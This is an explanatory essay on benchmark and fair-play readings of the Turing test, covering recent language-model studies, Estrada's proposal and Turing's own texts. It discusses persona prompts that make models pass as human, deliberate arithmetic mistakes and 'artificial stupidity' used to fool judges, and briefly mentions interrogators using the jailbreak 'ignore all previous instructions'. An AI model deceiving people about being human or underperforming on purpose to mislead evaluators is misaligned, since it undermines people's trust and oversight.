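# Benchmark and fair-play interpretations of the Turing test, and the Moral Turing Test

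## What is the Turing test, and how do machines do on it now?

The Turing test judges a machine by its conversation. An interrogator exchanges written messages with two hidden respondents, a person and a machine, and then says which is the machine. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick it out. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as the "imitation game", and philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed ever since about what a pass would show. They also disagree about what kind of test it is. On the benchmark reading, the test sets human performance as the level a machine must reach. On the fair-play reading, it requires people to judge a machine by the standards they apply to a person at the same task.

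The test depends on blinding, which means hiding from the judges whether a response came from a person or a machine. The usual standard for passing is indistinguishability, which means that judges can tell machine responses from human ones no more often than chance, or a stated threshold, allows. Philosophers later adapted the format to ethics in a Moral Turing Test, which limits the conversation to moral matters. In discussions of this test, moral agency means the capacity to act for moral reasons and to be answerable for what one does. Value alignment means the aim of making an AI system's behaviour conform to human values, whether or not the system is a moral agent.

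### The game of 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) opened with the question "Can machines think?" and immediately proposed replacing it. He argued that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", one would have to look for it in something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He based the replacement question on a game for three people.

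Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex and knows them only as X and Y. C puts written questions to both, then declares which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead C, and the woman tries to help C answer correctly. Turing asked whether C would be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part as when a man and a woman play.

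*The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosopher Jack Copeland in using the man-woman game to score the machine, which passes if interrogators do no better at spotting it than at spotting the man. Most experimenters since Turing have dropped the man-woman game. They ask interrogators to tell a person from a machine and compare the result with the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

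Turing also predicted that in about fifty years programmers would have computers, with a storage capacity of about 10⁹, playing so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the respondents correctly after five minutes of questions. People often mistake this forecast for a pass mark, by which a machine passes once it fools 30 per cent of its judges. The organisers of a 2014 competition at the University of Reading used that mark when they announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot with the persona of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed after fooling 33 per cent.

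But in that sentence Turing was predicting how well computers would play around the year 2000, not setting a standard for passing. By his own comparison, a machine that interrogators catch 70 per cent of the time has failed, unless they also catch the man about that often. Oppy and Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, describe the percentage, the length of the session and the number of exchanges as adjustable parameters of the test, and say Turing fixed them only for his prediction. On their view, he could have been badly wrong about the date and still have proposed a good test.

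### Language models in the three-party test

Twentieth-century programs fell far short of the forecast. Interrogators at the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest, identified the programs by asking fairly simple questions. Large language models, which learn to produce language from large quantities of text, have done better. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises early evidence from a 2023 online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. Players identified their partner correctly 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent of the time when the partner was a model.

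That was a two-party test, with one respondent instead of two. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used the same format with five-minute conversations. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real people and 22 per cent for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. An interrogator in this format can only compare the respondent with their own idea of how people talk, and can err by calling everyone human. Testing two respondents side by side removes both problems, since exactly one of them is a person.

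The most cited three-party result first circulated in 2025. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Each played eight rounds, half as interrogator and half as the human respondent. The interrogator held two conversations side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which respondent was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages.

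Jones and Bergen gave each model one of two prompts, which are written instructions supplied before the conversation begins. In the shorter prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they included some practical information such as recent news. In the longer persona prompt, they also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives win rates, the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

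| Respondent | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A win rate near 50 per cent could also mean that interrogators were bored and choosing at random. The study included ELIZA to rule this out, and interrogators in both groups picked the person over ELIZA far more often than chance. But they chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over the actual human in almost three games out of four, which is worse than chance and odd if the test measures likeness to people.

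### A test that the machine failed

Temtsin and colleagues objected that nobody who claimed a machine had passed the test had followed Turing's instructions, so they tried to follow them at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo and 37 with a man imitating a woman, putting the players in separate rooms and setting no time limit. They kept computer science and philosophy students out of the machine games because Turing had wanted non-expert interrogators. The interrogators identified the machine in 36 of 37 games but the man in only 16 of 37, so by Turing's comparison the machine failed badly.

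They attribute the disagreement with earlier studies to the missing time limit. Only four of their 74 games ended within five minutes, and the machine games lasted about 14 minutes on average. Yet their analysis found no link between how long a game lasted and whether the verdict was correct. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because interrogators who could stop at will presumably stopped once they felt sure. Jones and Bergen then ran a further study with 205 new Prolific workers, in which every game lasted a full 15 minutes and the median conversation had 22 messages. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, and it won 59 per cent of its games with the persona prompt. LLaMa won 56 per cent and ELIZA won 17 per cent.

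LLaMa provides the cleanest comparison because it had the same persona prompt both times. Its win rate among Prolific workers fell from 65 per cent at five minutes to 56 per cent at fifteen. Different people played, and with about 150 games at each length, the nine-point drop may be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if more time helps the interrogator a little. The drop is far too small to explain the result of 36 out of 37.

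The prompt is a more likely explanation than the time limit. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at their university, to answer "in formal language" in no more than two sentences, and to make frequent human-style grammatical errors. This persona was nothing like the slangy introvert in the San Diego study. Models in that study often failed within five minutes when they weren't given the introvert persona. GPT-4.5 with the short prompt, for example, did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. GPT-4-Turbo, an older model with an unhelpful prompt, would probably have lost with almost any time limit. This is a guess, because nobody has yet tested that model with both prompts and both time limits.

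Jones and Bergen think that a pass that depends on the prompt still counts as the machine's own. They argue that every AI system needs instructions of some kind and that developers could train the same behaviour into the model. They concede that the models could not work out how to seem human on their own, even after being told that this was the goal.

### Tests in 2026

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) kept the experimenter out of most of the prompt-writing by describing their experiment to the model and asking it to write the prompt. They used that prompt in 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2, played in Finnish in May 2026. They had preregistered a prediction that the model would fail, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish.

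The machine passed, with 17 final verdicts right, 16 wrong and three undecided. The score, right verdicts minus wrong ones divided by all verdicts, was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes, but each judge asked only about five questions because they were also answering someone else's during that time.

Thirty-six games is a small sample for a claim of this sort. A 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from their figures runs from roughly −0.30 to 0.36, and at the upper end judges would be right about two times in three. The model was also told to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a clue that judges might have used. Still, it did much better than GPT-4-Turbo did in New Zealand, and neither test had a time limit.

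No three-party test described here used a model newer than ChatGPT 5.2. The largest recent study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans and AI* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), is broader and looser in format than those tests. It collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, including image captioning, word association and colour estimation. It ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges.

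### Who is judging

In the San Diego data, changing only the judges moved LLaMa's win rate by almost twenty percentage points. Undergraduates could ask a supposed fellow student about campus slang or where to get lunch, and Jones and Bergen suspect that this common ground helped them. Neither judges' knowledge of language models nor how often they used chatbots predicted how well they would judge.

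Replacing human judges with machines makes a bigger difference. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could identify the human respondent in 557 pairs of conversations from the San Diego study. The original interrogators were right 54.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.9 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 75.9 per cent, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that uses the statistics of word choice, 89.4 per cent.

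The comparison somewhat favours the machines, because the best of them were released after the models they judged and may have been trained on similar output. The machines can also be fooled. The persona prompt cut Claude's accuracy from 96 to 59 per cent and the human interrogators' from 69 to 40 per cent. GPTZero's accuracy held steady against personas but was only 59 per cent against ELIZA, whose crude replies lack the statistical marks of a modern language model.

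In speech the order reverses, and human judges do better than AI judges. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that human judges of spoken dialogues were right 73 per cent of the time, while nine AI judges averaged 45 per cent and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63 per cent.

### What the judges were looking for

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, but in the San Diego games only 12 per cent of conversations touched on knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators made small talk, asked about feelings and opinions, and most often explained their verdicts by the way a respondent wrote. Verdicts that cited a respondent's lack of knowledge tended to be correct, so a machine could give itself away by knowing too much. In Finland, judges treated colloquial language as a sign of a human author in 23 exchanges and were right in two. The prompt ChatGPT wrote for itself there explicitly set the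 aim as seeming like a credible ordinary person, not seeming intelligent or helpful.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a respondent fits the interrogator's idea of a human and differs from their idea of a machine. This would explain how a model can seem more human than real people. The format does not need a human target. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, imitate one another and try to detect the imitation.

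The interrogator in a Turing test tries to identify the machine and does not grade the answers. Interrogators may fail to identify it because both respondents answered sensibly, or because both dodged the questions and made the same typing errors. Their failure therefore leaves open whether the machine has met a standard we would hold a person to or has only resembled a person.

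## How do the benchmark and fair-play readings differ?

The philosopher Daniel Estrada named the two readings in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2017). He thought most commentators used the benchmark reading (BTT), in which indistinguishability is the standard, and he classed the Moral Turing Test as an instance of it. He proposed the Fair Play Turing Test (FPTT), which a machine passes by meeting the standards already used for people.

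Estrada starts from a 1947 lecture in which Turing asked for "fair play" for machines. He takes Turing to have been worried about a double standard, where a person and a machine doing the same task are judged by different criteria or pass marks. On Estrada's interpretation, Turing would have denied that the differences between machines and people justify different standards, because of his work on universal computers, which can do the work of any other computer. If the brain is a machine that thinks, and a digital computer can do the work of any other machine, then a digital computer can think. On this reading, the test is meant to rid the judge of prejudice against machines and doesn't have to prove that they can behave like people.

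Estrada calls this syllogism sound but doesn't show that it is. Turing proved universality for machines that compute by step-by-step rules, and many critics of AI deny that the brain is such a machine. But the case for fair play doesn't depend on the syllogism. An examiner can hold two candidates to the same pass mark without any theory of how their minds work, and Estrada himself says that people can judge a machine unfairly whether or not it thinks.

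He is less clear about what a pass would show. In his abstract, he presents the imitation game as a condition of value alignment, not intelligence, so a machine that goes undetected shows a minimal alignment with the norms of conversation. Later in the paper, he says that people should call such a machine intelligent because they would call a person intelligent for holding the same conversation. The claim about intelligence fits his definition of the FPTT better, since people already make that inference about one another.

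Estrada had described the test earlier, in a blog post called *Chomsky's misreading of Turing* (2013), as a way to help people see the intelligence in their machines. He then traced the call for fair play through the AI debates of the twentieth century in his doctoral dissertation, *Rethinking machines* (2014). Other writers have made little use of the distinction. Estrada's paper has five citations in Scopus, an index of academic publications, according to his university's record, and the name "Fair Play Turing Test" seems not to be used outside the paper. No one seems to have published a criticism of the distinction, although a 2014 argument on a computer scientist's blog bears directly on one of its claims.

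### The readings as rules

Estrada did not state either reading as a formal rule. The two rules given here are a reconstruction that fills in details he left open.

Under the benchmark rule, the organisers fix a rate r before the test. Judges then play n games, naming the machine in each, and get k of them right. The machine passes if

k/n ≤ r.

Under the fair-play rule, the organisers pick a task at which people already assess one another. From that practice they copy the conditions, the scoring rule S and the pass mark m. The machine does the task under those conditions, and its performance x passes if

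S(x) ≥ m.

The choice of r can decide the result. Jones and Bergen (2025) first reported the San Diego study in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Interrogators correctly identified LLaMa as the machine in 62 per cent of games when it was given the short prompt. LLaMa therefore fails if r is 50 per cent and passes if r is 70 per cent, a figure borrowed from Turing's forecast. The choice of r does not settle whether a machine that met the 70 per cent figure would have shown any thought, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a separate, conceptual question.

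The benchmark rule also passes machines that judges can distinguish from people. Interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 with its persona for the real person so often that anyone who bet against their verdicts would usually have won. They had evidently noticed some difference between the respondents and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Under the fair-play rule, the organisers need a practice to copy, but they don't need a human opponent or anyone to identify the machine. An arithmetic exam has a time limit, a marking scheme and a pass mark, and competitive chess has a rating system, but ordinary conversation has nothing similar. People judge one another's intelligence by talking, but they don't write down a scoring rule, and they would probably disagree about the pass mark.

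Another difficulty is that Estrada uses "benchmark" for two different demands. His definition requires indistinguishability, or "perfect imitation". But he also says that developers who advertise their systems as "meeting or exceeding human performance", at tasks such as translation or image recognition, are carrying on Turing's legacy. This second demand is that a system score at least as well as people do. A program that translates better than any person meets it without resembling a person at translating.

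Resemblance to humans is not a reliable measure of ability, so researchers have devised other tests of intelligence. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives tests of skill at games as an example. In chess, computers overtook the best human players with moves that no human would have thought of, so a machine built to be indistinguishable from a grandmaster would have had to play worse.

### One exam, four machines

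Suppose a firm hires bookkeepers by giving them 20 long additions to do in half an hour and accepting anyone who gets at least 16 right. The average applicant gets 14. The firm gives four machines the same exam and a benchmark test, in which judges compare a machine's answers and working time with a human applicant's and try to identify the machine. A machine passes the benchmark test if the judges are right no more than 60 per cent of the time. The figures are invented.

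| What the machine does | Sums right | Judges identify it | Benchmark test | Fair-play test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 25 minutes and sometimes forgets to carry | 17 | 52% | Pass | Pass |
| Finishes in a second without a mistake | 20 | 99% | Fail | Pass |
| Copies the pace and mistakes of a weak applicant | 9 | 50% | Pass | Fail |
| Gives totals smaller than the numbers it added | 6 | 97% | Fail | Fail |

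The flawless machine fails the benchmark test because it is too good. It could pass by waiting 25 minutes and getting a few sums wrong, which would make it a worse bookkeeper. Turing knew about this problem. *The Turing Deception* (2022) quotes his remark that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by "slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic". In Turing's sample dialogue, the machine gets an addition wrong. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes this mistake to be deliberate and says a convincing machine would have to slow itself down and make random errors.

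The mimic of the weak applicant is the opposite case, because the judges can't pick it out but the firm would be foolish to hire it. The chatbot Eugene Goostman was a real example. As *No the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) points out, its programmers had it play a child who was not fluent in English, which gave it an excuse for bad answers. The researchers behind the Reading competition thought its occasional spelling mistakes added "human credibility", according to Coventry University's *Turing Test transcripts reveal how chatbot Eugene duped the judges*.

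Newer systems still gain from lowering their performance. The persona prompt in the San Diego study told the models to be a 19-year-old without "expansive world knowledge", to leave out full stops and apostrophes, and to keep most answers under five words. GPT-4.5 could have shown far more knowledge. Some interrogators took ELIZA for the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

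In *The Questioning Turing Test*, Damassino (2019) calls evasive, uncooperative conversation that passes because it seems human "artificial stupidity". Artificial fallibility, by contrast, means making occasional mistakes while still doing the task properly, as the machine that gets 17 sums right does. To catch artificial stupidity, Damassino reversed the roles, so that the hidden respondent questions the judge to complete an enquiry. The organisers score whether it succeeds, how few questions it needs and how human it seems. This design adds a test of performance but still requires resemblance to a human, so a brilliant but plainly inhuman questioner would lose marks.

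In the bookkeeping exam, a human-level bar set at the average applicant's score of 14 would give the same four verdicts as the fair-play test, so the two are easy to confuse. They would give different verdicts on a fifth machine with 15 sums right, which would beat the average applicant but not get the job. A person with 15 wouldn't get it either. If the firm were short of staff and lowered its pass mark to 12, a machine with 13 would get the job despite scoring below the average applicant. Estrada says that passing the FPTT implies something stronger than performing at human levels. This holds only if "human levels" means the level that people demand of one another, which may be higher or lower than the level they typically reach.

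### Hostile questions and "mere imitation"

Estrada argues that the hostile questioning common in demonstrations of the Turing test is unfair, because nobody would expect an intelligent person to hold up well under it. His example is Aaronson's 2014 conversation with the program Eugene Goostman. Aaronson asked whether a shoebox was bigger than Mount Everest, and the program said it would think about it later. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?", and it gave the same answer for an ant. Aaronson ignored the program's repeated questions about his job.

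Some readers of the blog complained that this was no way to talk to anyone. Aaronson replied that any mentally competent person who wanted to pass could do so easily, however abnormal the questions. Goostman was supposedly 13, but Aaronson said that he had known how many legs a camel has at that age. He seems right that a person could pass easily, since his questions were rude but not difficult.

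The San Diego data are also evidence against Estrada here. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange to see how respondents would react, or tried a "jailbreak" such as telling a respondent to ignore all previous instructions. If people coped with such treatment as badly as machines do, these tactics would not have helped interrogators tell the two apart. The evidence is not strong, because few interrogators used the tactics and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

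A better complaint about Aaronson's exchange is that he knew he was talking to a program and didn't put the same questions to a person. A reader wondered how many humans such a judge would take for machines. Aaronson answered that a human who failed would presumably still have the ability and had merely "failed to demonstrate that capacity in this particular trial", perhaps because of childish obstinacy or a broken computer. He made no such allowance for Goostman. That difference is reasonable here, since people have shown elsewhere that they know about camels and Goostman had not. But without such independent evidence, a judge who excuses one respondent's failures and counts the other's is applying a double standard. A judge can avoid this problem by putting the same hostile questions to two hidden respondents.

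Estrada makes a related claim about the oldest objection to the Turing test, that a machine might imitate intelligent behaviour without being intelligent. People rarely raise this doubt about one another, so a judge who accepts fluent conversation as good evidence of intelligence in a person but dismisses it as imitation in a machine may have changed the standard. Estrada says only that the doubt "could signal" such a change, and he allows that a different standard can be justified, such as stricter safety rules for driverless cars.

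But people sometimes suspect one another of mere imitation. A teacher who thinks a pupil has memorised a proof changes the numbers and asks again, and a patient may come to doubt that a confident man in a white coat is a doctor. Fair play allows this kind of doubt about machines, provided that it rests on evidence that would also count against a person and that the machine gets the same chance to answer it, with a new problem or a follow-up question. A critic who would reject the machine whatever it answered isn't assessing its performance.

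The critic can say that a machine's origin is evidence too. Engineers trained GPT-4.5 on human writing, and the experimenters told it to pass for human, so its fluency may be weaker evidence of other abilities than a person's fluency is. This is a fair reason to test the machine more widely, but it does not settle whether the machine has met the standard for its task.

### Nobody has to prove that they are human

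Estrada keeps the imitation game as an example of fair play. He argues that people think of someone who can hold a conversation as intelligent, so they should think the same of a machine that can hold one "without being detected as non-human". But people don't apply the condition of going undetected to each other. In conversation, they notice whether someone follows the point or knows the subject. They take it for granted that the other person is human and don't treat that as a sign of intelligence. So going undetected is not a fair-play standard by Estrada's own definition.

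He could answer that the hidden person in a Turing test does have to prove that they are human. Hill makes this point about Turing's game in *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?* Once a machine takes the man's place, the woman has to convince the interrogator that she is human. Hill complains that organisers give little thought to how she should do so, whether she may lie, and whether she can win or lose. The San Diego instructions did give human respondents the goal of convincing the interrogator that they were human. In that study the person and the machine had the same task, time limit and judge.

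Most of the people who played against GPT-4.5 with its persona lost, and nobody concluded that they were unintelligent or could not hold a conversation. If losing shows nothing about a person's intelligence, then the test's verdict is not a standard anyone uses to judge whether people are intelligent. Using it to judge only machines would be a double standard.

Websites sometimes ask people to prove that they are human. King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence* mentions companies that plan to identify people online by their mental limitations. One such limitation is the Stroop effect, the difficulty people have in naming the colour of a word's letters when the word spells a different colour. These checks control access to a site rather than measure ability. A machine would fail a Stroop check by naming the colours too easily, much as the flawless bookkeeper fails the benchmark test.

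Estrada's proposal can work without the condition. Judges could talk to a hidden respondent and rate how well it follows an argument or explains an idea, using the same scale they would use for a person. The machine would pass if its ratings reached the level that counts as good conversation in people. Someone would first have to write that scale, since there isn't one in everyday use. Detection may have looked attractive because it gives a clear score for a task that otherwise has none.

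### Blinding without a guessing game

The imitation game probably looks fair because of the blinding. Blinding is a procedure that organisers carry out before anyone gives a score, while indistinguishability is a pass mark for the machine. Universities use blinding without that pass mark when they put numbers instead of names on exam scripts. They do this to stop examiners from favouring people they know, and no examiner has to guess who wrote which script.

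In 1948, Turing described an experiment that can be run as either a benchmark test or a fair-play test. A rather poor chess player sits in one room and receives moves from another, where his opponent is either a second poor player or a man working through a chess program on paper. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) discuss the experiment in *Turing's First Imitation Game* and explain that sending only the moves keeps appearance, voice and other irrelevant physical features out of the judgement. If the organisers ask the player which opponent he had, they are running a benchmark test. If they ask who won, or have an expert grade the moves without knowing who made them, they are running a fair-play test with the same rooms and blinding.

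The benchmark test requires blinding, because a judge who already knows which respondent is the machine will always identify it. A fair-play test can sometimes do without it, because some results, such as a correct sum or a checkmate, count even if everyone knows a computer produced them. Blinding matters more when judges use discretion, as they do with an essay or a conversation, because prejudice can then affect the mark.

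Hill suggests a double-blind version of the Turing test in which neither respondent knows that a test is taking place, and she compares it to a teacher reading a student's paper. She wonders whether the human respondent would then be superfluous. Under the fair-play rule it would be, since the pass mark comes from an existing practice and the machine can take the test alone. The benchmark rule still requires a human respondent, because the machine has to be indistinguishable from one to pass.

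Separating the procedure from the pass mark is harder when judges can tell from the work who did it. Organisers can hide the flawless bookkeeper's speed by delaying its answers for half an hour, but they can't hide its perfect score without hiding what they want to measure. This does no harm when the task is arithmetic, but in conversation a judge who recognises a chatbot's style may lower the mark for that reason alone. Blinding would be complete only if nothing in the machine's replies identified it as a machine. Organisers could collect the marks before asking judges to guess, then check whether those who suspected a machine had marked lower. Lower marks from those judges would still not prove prejudice, because a bad answer can both lower the mark and raise suspicion.

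## Which reading fits what Turing wrote?

Turing discussed machine intelligence in lectures, reports and broadcasts between 1947 and 1952, and described three versions of the imitation game. The main texts, which Jack Copeland collected in *The Essential Turing* (2004), contain evidence for both readings. Turing often argued that people should judge machines as they judge one another, but in every version of the game the machine does well when someone mistakes it for a person.

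### Fair play in 1947

In February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing for the National Physical Laboratory. According to Copeland, this is the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Near the end, Turing took up an objection from mathematical logic. Logicians had shown that, for certain formal systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine can search for a proof and stop when it finds one, but if there is no proof it may search for ever. A machine that never makes a mistake must therefore sometimes give no answer. According to the objection, a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and eventually settle any formula. Estrada traces the objection to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, though the result Turing states is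 closer to one that he and Alonzo Church each proved in 1936.

Turing replied that "fair play must be given to the machine". Its designers could let it answer every time, though some answers would be wrong. But mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. Turing said people easily overlook a mathematician's blunders and give him another chance, while "the machine would probably be allowed no mercy". He accepted that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent, but the theorems left open how much intelligence a fallible machine might show.

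Turing's second plea was about training. He compared a mathematician's years of training to putting programs into a machine. He thought it unreasonable to expect a machine to work out a great deal on its own, since no person adds very much to the body of knowledge either. He said the machine also needed "contact with human beings" so that it could adapt to their standards, and suggested chess because an opponent's moves would provide that contact.

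Turing's 1947 lecture contains the strongest evidence for the fair-play reading in any of the texts. Turing describes a person and a machine making the same kind of mistake at the same task, and he objects that people forgive only the person. Estrada is right to call that a double standard. But the lecture doesn't describe an imitation game or a judge trying to identify a machine, so it is better evidence of how Turing thought people should judge machines than of how he meant the test he published three years later to work.

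Estrada also departs from the wording in places. He takes Turing to mean that it is strange to demand occasional mistakes from a machine as proof of intelligence, since nobody demands them from a mathematician. In the lecture, Turing proposes to allow the machine mistakes, and complains that people will not excuse them, but nobody in it demands them. Estrada adds that the plea concerns the standards of judgement and not the machine's intelligence, but Turing was concerned with both, since he asked for fair play for machines "when testing their I.Q."

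Estrada's appeal to universal computers also goes further than the passage. Turing discussed universal machines earlier in the lecture, and Copeland calls him a leading early exponent of the theory that the brain is in effect a digital computer. But Turing's reply to the objection relies only on the observation that mathematicians make mistakes.

Estrada's fair-play test covers only the standards of evaluation, so it leaves out Turing's plea for training. An examiner could use the same marking scheme for two candidates when only one had been taught the subject, and Turing would presumably have called that unfair. Estrada connects the plea with value alignment because Turing wanted machines to learn human standards. But Turing's example was chess, so he probably had standards of play and reasoning in mind more than moral values.

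### Chess and an "emotional concept"

In 1948 Turing wrote *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for the National Physical Laboratory that he never published. In its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he claimed that the extent to which we regard something as intelligent is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by its own properties. He added that if we can explain and predict what it does, we are little tempted to imagine intelligence in it. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent because one of them had found out the rules it followed.

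Turing then described the chess experiment with the paper program. He said that the player "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing", and that he had carried out a less idealised version himself. He was interested in whether the player could tell the opponents apart, and said nothing about who won. This is only moderate evidence for the benchmark reading, because Turing set no pass mark and did not say that a program which fooled the player would be intelligent.

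The remark about our state of mind may support the fair-play reading, if Turing meant that knowing how a machine works prejudices people against it. Philosophers disagree about whether he did. He was plainer elsewhere in the report, where he compared the view that a machine's intelligence merely reflects its maker's to crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (2020) that Turing used the comparison again in a 1951 radio talk, saying that a learning machine's surprises should please us much as a pupil's do. Both comparisons are fairly strong evidence for fair play, because Turing wanted the machine to get credit on the same terms as the pupil.

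### The 1950 paper

The phrase "fair play" does not appear in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Estrada suggests that Turing was writing for a popular audience and feared that a plea on behalf of machines, including unintelligent ones, would confuse his readers. This is a guess, but Turing still makes his 1947 argument there without the phrase. When he returns to the objection from logic, he remarks that people give too many wrong answers themselves to be very pleased when a machine gives one.

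The best evidence for fair play in the paper is Turing's answer to Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester. In 1949 Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. Turing told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a computer should not eventually "compete on equal terms" in any field of the human intellect. He added that sonnets made the comparison a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet.

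In 1950 Turing replied that Jefferson's demand, applied consistently, would prevent anyone from knowing that other people think. We avoid the difficulty by a polite convention that everyone thinks. Turing then imagined an oral examination in which the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet why one phrase would not do as well as another. Examiners use this method to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it parrot-fashion, and Turing described it as his game with player B left out. This examination is the closest thing in the paper to a fair-play test, because the candidate succeeds by giving good answers and doesn't have to pass for anyone else.

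Turing also explained that he kept the players out of sight because he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. This strongly supports a fair-play reading of the blinding, which protects the man as well as the machine, but it is not evidence about the pass mark.

His next paragraph supports the benchmark reading. He wrote that critics might complain that "the odds are weighted too heavily against the machine". A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection very strong and answered only that it need not trouble us if a machine could still play the game satisfactorily. If he had meant the game to hold both players to one standard, he would have needed to change the rules or deny that the odds were uneven. He did neither,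 and went on to assume that the machine's best strategy was to give the answers a man would naturally give.

The clearest evidence for the benchmark reading is Turing's advice about arithmetic. In 1950 he considered the objection that an interrogator could unmask the machine with a few sums, because it would be too accurate. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes to confuse the interrogator. These mistakes hide the machine's identity, and it would be better at arithmetic without them. In 1947 he had defended a different kind of mistake, which a machine could not avoid if it attempted every problem. He also allowed for unintended mistakes in the 1950 discussion, where he says that we must expect a machine that reasons by induction to reach some false conclusions.

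### A jury in 1952

In 1952 the BBC broadcast a discussion between Turing, Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In it, Turing replaced the interrogator with a jury of people who were not experts on machines. To pass, the machine had to fool a considerable proportion of them by pretending to be a man. The jury would question one respondent at a time, and some would be men, so jurors could not simply say "machine" every time.

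This version supports the benchmark reading most strongly of the three. Turing said outright that the machine had to pretend to be a man, and he allowed it tricks such as pausing before an answer and making spelling mistakes. He also allowed the jury to be hostile, and they could accuse the respondent of only pretending to be a man, as if in a law court. So Estrada, who calls hostile questioning unfair, is objecting to something Turing explicitly permitted.

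Newman described the rules rather differently. He understood that nobody could go behind the scenes to criticise the machine's method, and that everyone had to "abide by the scoring on correct answers". Scoring correct answers would suit a fair-play test, but Turing's jurors were to decide whether they were talking to a man. Proudfoot says that Turing agreed with Newman, while Wheeler's *Deceptive Appearances* (2020) says only that Turing did not object. Neither agreement nor a failure to object is enough to outweigh Turing's own account of the jury's job.

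In the same broadcast, Turing described people who watch a machine do something impressive and then say that they "wouldn't call it thinking". *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (Proudfoot, 2022) cites a recent example, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who concluded from the chess computer Deep Blue's success against Garry Kasparov that chess did not require thought after all. Critics who deny that the machine is thinking have a double standard if they still count a grandmaster's chess as thinking, but if they stop counting that too, they have changed the standard and applied it to everyone.

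### Behaviour, inner processes and the judge's response

Most commentators have been less interested in fairness than in how success at the game relates to thinking. The usual interpretation is behaviourist, meaning that a machine that behaves intelligently is intelligent, whatever goes on inside it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block formulated this idea of intelligence as a disposition to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs. The best evidence for the behaviourist interpretation is Newman's remark about not going behind the scenes. Behaviourism is compatible with fair play if people also apply it to one another, but it doesn't explain the design of the game. Proudfoot asks why a behaviourist would include deception and a human opponent when it would be simpler to give the machine a series of problems. An interrogator's mistake is also a poor measure of a machine's behaviour,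 since the interrogator may be gullible or the programmer lucky.

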